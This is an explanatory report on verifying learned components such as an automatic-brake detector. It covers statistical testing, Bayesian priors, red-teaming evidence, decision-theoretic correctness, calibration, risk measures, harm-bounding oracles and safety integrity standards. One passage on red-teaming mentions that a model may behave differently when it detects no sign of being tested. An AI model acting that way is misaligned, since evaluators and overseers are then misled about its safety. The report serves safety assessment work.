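The zero-failure rule becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose permitted probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, equivalent to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, one copy on test would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before the first failure. A zero-failure test with 95% confidence takes three times as long.

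They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from how a program improves as bugs are removed. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The only exception they found is a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This exception doesn't apply to a brake that processes several pictures a second.

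Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a self-driving car's reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Simple arithmetic gives a similar range. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, then by the rule of three a car must drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. If the car actually causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that it is safer takes about 14 billion miles. If it causes 5% fewer, the test takes about 240 billion.

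Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive such distances. A larger fleet would need less time but would still have to drive the same total distance. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety. At the rates above, a car five times as deadly as a human driver would still have a 61% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

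### Adding prior evidence

These calculations assume that engineers know nothing about the system before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that engineers usually know something, for instance from simulations or proofs about a simple emergency-stop system. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers can justify one, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of the prior that they made up.

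Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part that they can justify. Suppose engineers believe with probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal p₀. Many prior distributions agree with this belief, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is within a limit δ, where δ is above p₀, is at least

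θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − δ)ⁿ]

For the brake, let the goal be 1 miss in 10,000 obstacles and the limit 0.2%. The number of trials that bring the confidence to 95% depends on the prior belief:

| Prior belief that the detector meets its goal | Obstacle trials without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,704 |
| 50% | 1,549 |
| 80% | 820 |
| 90% | 393 |

Strong prior evidence therefore makes most of the testing unnecessary, while weak evidence requires a longer test than the classical 1,497. Unlike the classical result, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this particular detector meets the limit, given the prior belief.

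The method requires much more testing after a failure. If a car's limit is 1 death per 100 million miles, its goal is 100 times better, and the prior belief that it meets the goal is 90%, about 75 million miles without a death are enough. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets its goal is about as safe as physically possible, so a single death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. Zhao and colleagues mention 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as a possible physical floor. With that floor, one death raises the required distance to about 1.7 billion miles, compared with about 470 million under the classical rule.

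Conservative Bayesian inference answers part of the objection from rare failures, though Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify. The prior belief is also hard to justify for a learned component. They suggest estimating it from how often similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of faults. Few learned components have such a record, so Zhao and colleagues would rely mainly on conventional safety subsystems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that high prior confidence could make road testing feasible, but adds that the tests must use the same version of the software. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every month would have little time to collect evidence about any one version.

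Salako and Muhammad study logs that count a classifier's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. They show that seemingly reasonable attempts to use such logs conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Whether existing methods give provable guarantees

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. Exact solvers handle only small networks or changes to a few inputs. Tests that try to activate as many parts of a network as possible are only weakly connected to actual faults. Tests that concentrate on realistic inputs find more meaningful faults but cannot rule out others. Failures of neural networks are so easy to find that a faultless network for a real-world task is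 implausible.

As a general claim this is too strong. The proof of property φ₃ for ACAS Xu is a provable guarantee, and so is a certificate from randomised smoothing. Bensalem and colleagues themselves want a statement of the form

Pr(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

and the zero-failure rule already provides one if the trials are independent draws from the operating conditions. Their claim is right about very low failure rates and about conditions that nobody has sampled. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning-enabled systems, is more careful: testing gives no formal guarantees, and statistical verification gives only probabilistic ones.

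Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to find which failures matter. They then analyse the learned component in detail and attach a statistical guarantee to each statement about the component in the system's specification, such as "the picture shows a pedestrian".

To obtain that guarantee, engineers would run the network alongside a monitor. The monitor groups earlier inputs by their features inside the network and encloses each group in a box. Some boxes contain inputs that the network handled correctly, and others contain inputs that it got wrong. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls in a good box and rejects it if it falls in a bad one. One bound limits the error rate within each box, and another limits how often the monitor is wrong about whether a new input falls within the confirmed boxes.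 Engineers also have to measure how often the monitor rejects decisions, because one that rejects everything would be safe but useless.

Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work. Adding the allowed errors would work but would need a lot of data. Splitting a total allowance of 5% for false bounds equally among 1,000 boxes gives each box 0.005%. Showing an error rate below 0.2% in every box then takes 4,947 fresh examples per box without an error, or about 5 million in total. One test of the whole monitored network needs only 1,497 examples but would not show which kinds of input are dangerous.

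### What red-teaming can prove

The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Kaur asks how far a clean result should change our beliefs about two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is p, or that it is half as high. After n independent prompts without harm, the odds of the higher rate shrink by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

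AdvBench, a common test set, has 520 prompts. A clean result on it makes a rate of p about 14 times less likely relative to p/2 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 times less likely if p is 0.1%. Testers need 299 prompts when p is 1%, and 2,995 when p is 0.1%, to keep a model with rate p from having a 5% or greater chance of a clean result. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of p relative to p/2 once p falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Comparing p with a rate of almost zero instead of p/2 would make the test at most about twice as efficient, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms does not depend much on the choice of p/2.

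If the prompts are independent, a test that finds no harmful answers establishes an upper bound on the rate of such answers. For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57% with 95% confidence. A clean result does not prove that the model is incapable of the harm, whereas one reproducible harmful answer is strong evidence that it is capable. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety tests are worthless, but recommends that laboratories report the bound, not just that they observed no harm.

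Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. If a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Laboratories can estimate a campaign's success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost none report it. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the previous answers.

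All these bounds apply only to the prompts in the test. Kaur compared two test sets, one of them AdvBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real queries may not be the right comparison for deliberate attacks, and no large public collection of such attacks exists. Without an assumption that links the test to actual use, a test that finds no failures gives no upper bound on harm in use. Tests may also miss behaviour that a model shows only in conditions the testers do not reproduce, such as when it detects no sign that it is being tested.

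How strong the evidence should be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers both hypotheses equally likely and releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, so the regulator should require evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at a rate of 0.01%.

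## Correctness as the best decision under uncertainty

In Kaur's last example, a regulator considers one mistake 100 times as bad as another. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, builds such weights into the definition of correctness. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss when the true state of the world is y and the system takes action a. Given the available information x, the correct decision is

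a*(x) = the action a with the lowest E[ℓ(y, a) | x]

where E stands for the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities.

For the brake, suppose that a missed obstacle costs 1,000, a needless stop costs 1, and a right decision costs nothing. If an obstacle is present with probability p, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p. The car should therefore brake if

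1,000p > 1 − p, that is, p > 1/1,001

which is slightly less than 0.1%.

A correct decision can still have a bad outcome. Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes that each have a 0.05% chance of containing an obstacle, and that a collision counts as a loss of 1,000 and a needless stop as a loss of 1. The car should drive on every time. It will hit about five obstacles, for a total loss of about 5,000, whereas braking every time would give a total loss of about 9,995. Driving on was correct even in the five scenes that ended in collisions, because the car had no information that distinguished those scenes from the others, though an investigator who looked only at the collisions might call the decisions wrong.

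### The best of the four detectors

With these losses, the four detectors have the following averages per approach:

| Detector | Loss from misses | Loss from needless stops | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (never brakes) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A (always brakes) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P | 0.1 | 0.0495 | 0.1495 |
| Q | 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.208 |

P is the best of the four only because of the numbers we chose. N is best if a miss is less than 5 times as bad as a needless stop, P is best between 5 and 1,650 times, Q between 1,650 and 79,200, and A above that. The best choice also depends on how often obstacles appear. If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop but obstacles appear in more than 1 in 61 approaches, Q is better than P.

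Even the best detector on the list may discard useful information by returning only "obstacle" or "clear". On the original road, an obstacle is present in one in six of the cases where P returns "obstacle", yet braking is clearly right. If obstacles instead appear in 10% of approaches, the chance of an obstacle after P returns "clear" is about 0.12%, which is still high enough that the car should brake. A component that returned a probability would let engineers change the braking threshold when the losses change, without retraining the network.

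### Probabilities good enough to act on

The controller then depends on those probabilities. Let y be 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if not, and let f(x) be the reported probability. The detector is fully calibrated if

E[y | f(x) = v] = v for every reported value v

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) explains that calibration matters because, if forecasts are fully calibrated, no rule that uses only the forecast does better than acting as if the forecast were true.

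Suppose instead that the detector reports a 0.05% chance of an obstacle for a group of pictures of which 0.5% show one. The car drives on, with an expected loss of 5 per case. Braking would have reduced that to 0.995, so the error adds about 4. If the detector reports 5% when the true figure is 50%, the error adds no loss, because the car brakes either way.

Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. On a road where 1% of approaches have an obstacle, a detector that reports 1% for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but the car always brakes because 1% exceeds the braking threshold.

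Scoring rules measure calibration and informativeness together by comparing each forecast with what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the proper ones, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. A rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Squared error is an example. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

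p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest only at q = p. Absolute error looks just as reasonable but is not proper. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), so whenever p is below one half, the best report is zero. Engineers who trained a brake on absolute error would be rewarding it for becoming detector N in most scenes.

A strictly proper score can still give little weight to the errors that matter. Reporting 5% instead of 50% adds 0.2025 to the expected squared error, while reporting 0.05% instead of 0.5% adds about 0.00002. The first mistake is harmless and the second causes collisions, yet the first counts 10,000 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, it still counts about 120 times as much.

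Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore define calibration in terms of decisions. Take a class of loss functions, and let δ be any decision rule that is optimal for one of them. Forecasts are decision calibrated for the class if, for every such ℓ and δ with the same available actions,

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(f(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(f(x)))]

Here ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and y is the real one. Anyone whose losses belong to the class is then guaranteed that no rule designed for other losses in the class would give them a lower average loss, and that they can calculate their average loss before they see any outcomes.

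For a brake with one fixed threshold, the average forecast only needs to match the frequency of obstacles in each of two groups, the pictures with forecasts above the threshold and those with forecasts below it. Errors within each group can cancel out. Suppose that 10% of the pictures below the threshold have a forecast of 0.05% and a true frequency of 0.5%, while the other 90% have a forecast of 0.08% and a true frequency of 0.03%. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 0.077%, so this group passes. Someone who knew about the errors would brake for the first 10%, but the guarantee is not enough to identify those pictures.

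Decision calibration helps most when there are many classes, because full calibration requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes, while decision calibration for a limited number of actions requires only polynomially many. Zhao, Kim and colleagues repeatedly search for the division of forecasts with the largest average errors, then shift the forecasts to correct those errors. The search is difficult, so in practice they approximate it. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions.

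The method was tested on pictures of skin lesions in seven categories. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat patients. Its actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied before the correction, and almost matched them afterwards. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The guarantee concerns averages over a population, so a hospital can't use it to promise any one patient a low expected loss. It also fails if the population changes in a way that makes the forecasts miscalibrated.

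### Minimax and regret

Expected loss requires a probability for every possible state. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes two criteria for people who cannot credibly supply one. Let L(a, s) be the expected loss of action a if s is the true state. Minimax chooses the action with the lowest worst-case loss:

min over a of max over s of L(a, s)

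Minimax regret compares each loss with the best that anyone could have done in the same state:

min over a of max over s of [L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s)]

Suppose engineers know only that the probability of an obstacle in a certain kind of scene lies between 0.01% and 0.15%. The two criteria then disagree:

| Action | Highest expected loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9999 | 0.8999 |
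| Drive on | 1.5 | 0.5015 |

The vehicle brakes under minimax and drives on under minimax regret. With these losses, whenever the interval contains the threshold, minimax regret is equivalent to using the interval's midpoint, here 0.08%, as the probability. Minimax is close to using the upper end. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) recounts that the statistician Abraham Wald considered minimax reasonable when there is no prior distribution, and that Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret because he found minimax too conservative.

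Both criteria still depend on an interval that somebody has to justify. If the upper end rises from 0.15% to 0.3%, both lead to braking. If engineers know nothing, so the interval runs from 0 to 100%, both make the car behave like detector A.

Manski also shows that minimax regret favours diversification when a planner can divide a population between two treatments. A fleet operator using this rule would brake in about 36% of the scenes above, chosen at random, which lowers the highest regret from 0.50 to 0.32. This makes sense for a planner who wants to limit the total error, but it would be hard to explain to a pedestrian hit by a car that didn't brake because of a random draw.

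Kiyani and colleagues limit the worst case to the sets of true frequencies compatible with a forecaster's stated guarantee, and choose the rule that does best under the least favourable set. This is pure minimax when there is no guarantee, but under full calibration the rule is to trust the forecast, because no other frequencies are possible. They prove that decision calibration is already enough to make trusting the forecast the best rule in this sense. In the example with cancelling errors, braking for all forecasts of 0.05% would help if those forecasts were too low, but would add about 0.5 to the loss per case if they were accurate.

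### Conditional value at risk

Another family of criteria keeps the probabilities but concentrates on the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss Z in the worst share 1 − α of cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z is among the worst 1 − α of outcomes]

At α = 0 this measure equals the expected loss, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst-case loss. An older measure, value at risk (VaR), is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below in at least a share α of cases.

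VaR can rank the wrong detector first. N causes no loss in exactly 99% of approaches, so its VaR at the 99% level is zero, whereas A, P and Q all have a VaR of 1. Making the loss from a collision a million times larger would not change this. Over two independent approaches, N has a 1.99% chance of at least one miss, so its VaR for the pair is 1,000, although its VaR for each approach is zero. This violates subadditivity, the condition that the risk of a combination should not exceed the sum of the separate risks. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) proposes six axioms for risk measures, including subadditivity. Expected cost, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, but VaR does not. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) also excludes VaR from the "coherent" measures because it is not subadditive, though it accepts that each measure has its uses.

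CVaR has a difficulty of its own, which is that engineers must decide what counts as one case. Suppose a car makes 10,000 independent approaches a year:

| Detector | Expected loss per approach | Mean of the worst 1% of approaches | Mean of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 1,000 | over 120,000 |
| A | 0.99 | 1 | about 9,900 |
| P | 0.1495 | 11 | about 4,900 |
| Q | 0.208 | 2 | about 3,500 |

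The best option differs in each column. Over single approaches, CVaR favours always braking, because the loss from a needless stop is at most 1. Over a year, the needless stops add up, and Q becomes the best compromise. A claim that a detector minimises CVaR therefore means little without the period and the value of α.

### The best that a machine can do

All of these criteria ignore the time it takes to decide, but a car keeps moving while its network computes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from perfect rationality. Let V(f, E) be the average value of following the function f, which maps observations to actions, across a set of environments E with known probabilities. A perfectly rational agent follows

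f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

This does not require omniscience, because the agent chooses by its own beliefs about the outcomes. It does require choosing the best action at every instant, which no real program can do in a complicated environment. A chess program that always finds the best move may need 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. Russell and Subramanian therefore maximise over programs instead:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

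They call a program that achieves this maximum bounded-optimal, and work out simple cases using a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the slowest one is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, the slowest procedure alone earns 0.21 on average and the middle one earns 0.25, so the middle one is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

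Some program always meets this definition, since one of the finitely many programs that fit on the machine must be the best. That program may still be unacceptable. On a computer too slow to run any useful network, the best braking program might be one that always stops the car. To prove that a program is optimal, engineers have to know the environment's probabilities and compare the program with every alternative. This is possible for a short list of procedures with known rewards, but nobody can do it for every network that a car's computer could run.

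### Correct relative to beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, ask for something easier to prove, namely that a program chooses correctly given its beliefs. By "beliefs" they mean the statements that the program currently stores as true. The usual safety property is

□ ¬bad

where □ means "at all future moments", so nothing bad ever happens. They replace it with

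□ B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes that". The verifier no longer needs a model of the outside world. It feeds the program every possible combination of incoming information and follows every resulting run.

One example from Dennis and colleagues is a cruise control that tries to reach the speed limit, brakes when the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe, and obeys the driver within limits. They proved that whenever the program accelerates, it believes the distance to be safe, even if the driver has asked it to accelerate. They did not prove that the distance is safe. Other researchers had already established which distances prevent collisions, and Dennis and colleagues assume that the car applies that result correctly.

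This definition separates errors in decision from errors in perception. A controller that brakes exactly when the reported probability exceeds 1/1,001 is correct by this definition, even if its detector reports zero for every image and the car hits every obstacle. A proof that the controller follows the right rule is much more useful when the forecasts are decision-calibrated, because the expected loss calculated from them then equals the actual average loss.

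### Whose losses, and which model

None of this determines the ratio of 1,000 to 1. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who held that society, not the economist, is responsible for choosing the values a policy should serve. That choice is especially awkward for the brake because needless stops affect passengers, while many of the collisions harm pedestrians.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) considers several ways to combine the risks to everyone on the road. The Bayes principle minimises the average risk, the equality principle minimises the differences between risks, and the maximin principle, which derives from John Rawls's theory of justice, minimises the risk to whoever is worst off. If one path gives a passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 3, while another gives each of them 2.5, the Bayes principle selects the first path and the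 others select the second. The equality principle can't be the only criterion, because it would also rank a path that gives both people a risk of 4 above the first path.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) adds that a fair distribution should consider how vulnerable people are and whether they freely consented to the risk. A passenger has at least chosen to get into the car. In large simulations, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared a planner that counts only the vehicle's own risk, one that counts only other people's, and one that counts both. Counting everyone's risk substantially changed how risk was distributed and reduced the total. But not everyone was necessarily better off, so the choice between these principles remains a moral one.

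A second objection is that the model behind the probabilities may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Suppose a detector reports a one-in-a-million chance of an obstacle, but there is a 10% chance that snow has made its reports worthless, in which case the ordinary frequency of 1% applies. The overall probability is then

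0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1001%

which is just above the braking threshold. Even a report of zero would not change the decision. This correction works only for failures that engineers have thought of. Manski notes that decision theory assumes a complete list of possible states and does not attempt to deal with states missing from it.

The third objection is that expected loss permits rare catastrophes in exchange for convenience. By choosing P over Q, we accept more missed obstacles to avoid needless stops. If we refuse all such trades, we are left with detector A, and few people would buy a car that stops at every crossing. But if we accept some trades, enough small conveniences will outweigh a death. One way to avoid this is to set a separate risk limit for each harm and minimise inconvenience only within those limits.

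Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If the loss from a catastrophe is C times the loss from taking a precaution, the probability threshold for taking the precaution is 1/(C + 1), which approaches zero as C grows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this conclusion with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned of danger without large statistical trials. It also discusses the Pascal's mugging objection, that anyone could then forbid almost anything by claiming a sufficiently terrible outcome. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI, but the general rule still has no lower limit on the probabilities that count.

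### Bounding harm over all plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, address the problem that the model may be wrong. They want a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm is too high. Since nobody knows which theory of the world is true, they look for an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds across all plausible theories. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one.

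Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), and observed data D update it to P(τ | D). The method ranks the theories by their updated probabilities and keeps those that satisfy

P(τ | D) ≥ α × (the total probability of τ and all theories ranked above it)

The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns to the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds in every situation and at every time. The data need not be independent or come from an unchanging distribution. They also prove a simpler result for independent data. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of plausibility and predicted harm gives a valid bound, though the proof does not determine how many are enough.

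For example, suppose a camera shows a clear road and the brake's software considers three theories:

- The camera works normally (95%), so the chance of an obstacle is 0.01%.
- The lens is dirty (4.9%), so it is 0.5%.
- The camera has failed (0.1%), so it is 1%.

The average over the theories is 0.035%, so driving on minimizes expected loss. If the true theory had a prior probability of at least 10% and δ is 5%, engineers can set α to 0.004, which keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 0.5%, well above the braking threshold. If they can only assume a prior of at least 1%, α has to be below 0.0005. This also keeps the theory that the camera has failed, and the bound rises to 1%.

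The method's drawback is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. With α close to zero, the program rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, which was sometimes safer and sometimes not. The experiment therefore does not show that the bound gives better decisions than the average, although the bound has a guarantee that the average lacks.

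The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list, so it does not cover hazards that nobody has thought of. For realistic systems, calculating the updated probabilities and finding the most pessimistic theory are open problems. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks for this, and ask how to prevent the system that proposes actions from learning to exploit those networks' errors.

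Even a valid bound applies to only one action at a time. In the game, a limit of 10% per action permits about a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 actions, so anyone setting the limit also has to consider how many decisions the system will make.

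## Correctness as tolerable risk

Safety engineers start from the harms they want to prevent and set risk limits for the whole system over a stated period. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected. Following an international guide for safety standards, Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, define risk as the combination of a harm's severity and the probability that it occurs. In this sense, a learned component is correct if the system that contains it keeps the risk of each harm within its limit.

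The National Academies committee describes the usual procedure, in which engineers identify the hazards and their causes, estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, and decide how to reduce the risk. They write these decisions down as safety requirements, design the system to meet them, test it, and monitor it in use.

This analysis finds at least two hazards for the automatic brake, and each needs its own limit. The car may hit an obstacle that the detector misses, or it may stop needlessly and be hit by the car behind.

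### Limits for the four detectors

Suppose the limit is 2 missed obstacles per 100,000 approaches. Detector N misses 1,000 and detector P misses 10, so both fail. Detector A misses none and detector Q misses 1, so both pass. P has the lowest expected loss of the four, but it still fails because convenience cannot compensate for misses above the limit.

This limit is not enough to choose between A and Q. British safety law also requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this rule, an operator who meets the limit must still make every further improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

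To apply the rule, suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit. The operator then has to accept up to 3,000 needless stops to prevent one miss. Replacing P with Q adds 1,650 needless stops per miss prevented, so the operator would have to choose Q even if P had met the limit. Replacing Q with A adds 79,200 per miss prevented, so Q is good enough. The factor of three is a judgement, and a factor of 80 would require A.

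A limit on the second hazard of 10,000 needless stops per 100,000 approaches would rule out Q, which causes 19,800, and none of the four detectors would then pass both limits. Risk limits can reject every option, whereas minimising expected loss always selects one. Rejecting them all is right if every option is too dangerous, though it may tempt a manufacturer to loosen a limit after seeing the results.

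### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, groups failure limits into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The instrument maker PR electronics lists them as follows:

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
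| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first scale is for functions that have to act at most once a year, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve, and the second is for functions that act more often. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, a frequently used function at SIL 1 may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours. To choose a level, engineers can calculate the necessary reduction in risk or use a qualitative method such as a severity matrix. Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives examples of both.

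Q's rating depends on which scale is used. Q misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, which looks like SIL 2 on the first scale. But a car that makes 10,000 approaches a year, in 500 hours of driving, meets about 100 obstacles, so the second scale applies. Q then misses 0.1 obstacles a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour of driving, which is 20 times the maximum for SIL 1.

Engineers also have to divide the limit among the components. According to Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, the failure rates of all components in the chain must add up to no more than the maximum for the level. Suppose the whole brake may fail dangerously 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. If the camera accounts for 2 × 10⁻⁸, the controller for 10⁻⁸ and the mechanical brakes for 3 × 10⁻⁸, that leaves 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the detector. If the detector encounters one obstacle every five hours, it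 may miss only 1 in 5 million. Q misses 5,000 times as many, and by the zero-failure rule, testing for this limit would take about 15 million obstacles.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Engineers assign them by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether the driver could still prevent it. At ASIL D, the rate at which random hardware failures violate the safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for ASIL B and C, and ASIL A has no limit.

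These targets cover parts that break at random, such as a sensor that wears out. Software does not wear out, and Kaindl and Kramer point out that ISO 26262 includes no explicit estimate of its failure probability. The standard assumes that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. IEC 61508 does not require a failure probability for software either. The *SIL Methodology Brochure* from the engineering company ABB describes the verification of a level as "far more than a quantitative exercise", because engineers must also examine the system's architecture and guard against systematic faults.

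A neural network fits neither category well. It does not wear out, but careful programming does not remove its errors. A detector may run as its developers intended, on working hardware, and still classify a pedestrian in dark clothes as part of the road. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses hazards like this, which arise although nothing has broken. Kaindl and Kramer note that an annex to its 2019 predecessor mentioned a few problems of machine learning, such as bias in the training data, but only for information.

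### Fault trees and shared causes

Since no single detector meets both limits, engineers might install two and brake if either reports an obstacle. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a hazard and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". Here the car drives on towards an obstacle only if the first detector misses it and the second one misses it too. If each misses 1% independently, both miss

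0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Suppose instead that a fraction β of each detector's misses has a shared cause, such as low sun, that makes both fail together. If p is the miss rate of each detector, the probability that both miss is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. The pair misses about eleven times as many obstacles as it would if the detectors failed independently, and nearly all of the misses come from the shared cause. A third detector with the same weakness would reduce the figure only to 0.10%.

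Two detectors with P's error rates would still be a good choice. If they share a tenth of their misses, the pair misses about 1.1 obstacles per 100,000 approaches. If their false alarms are independent, it also causes about 9,650 needless stops, so it meets both limits. Its expected loss is about 0.107 per approach, lower than for any of the four single detectors. But if the detectors share more than about 19% of their misses, the pair misses more than 2 obstacles per 100,000 approaches and no longer meets the limit on misses.

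There is good reason to expect shared misses. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson took 27 programs that different people had written separately from the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Those were ordinary programs, but networks trained on similar pictures share a further weakness, because they tend to do worse on rare cases and the same cases are rare for both. Suppose 2% of obstacles appear in near darkness, and each detector misses 40% of these and 0.2% of the rest. Each then misses about 1% of all obstacles. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.32% of all obstacles, which is 32 times the product of their overall miss rates.

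### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) depends heavily on the assumption of independence. It covers driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour. It allows the detector to miss an obstacle and report a clear track at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. The limit can be this high because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

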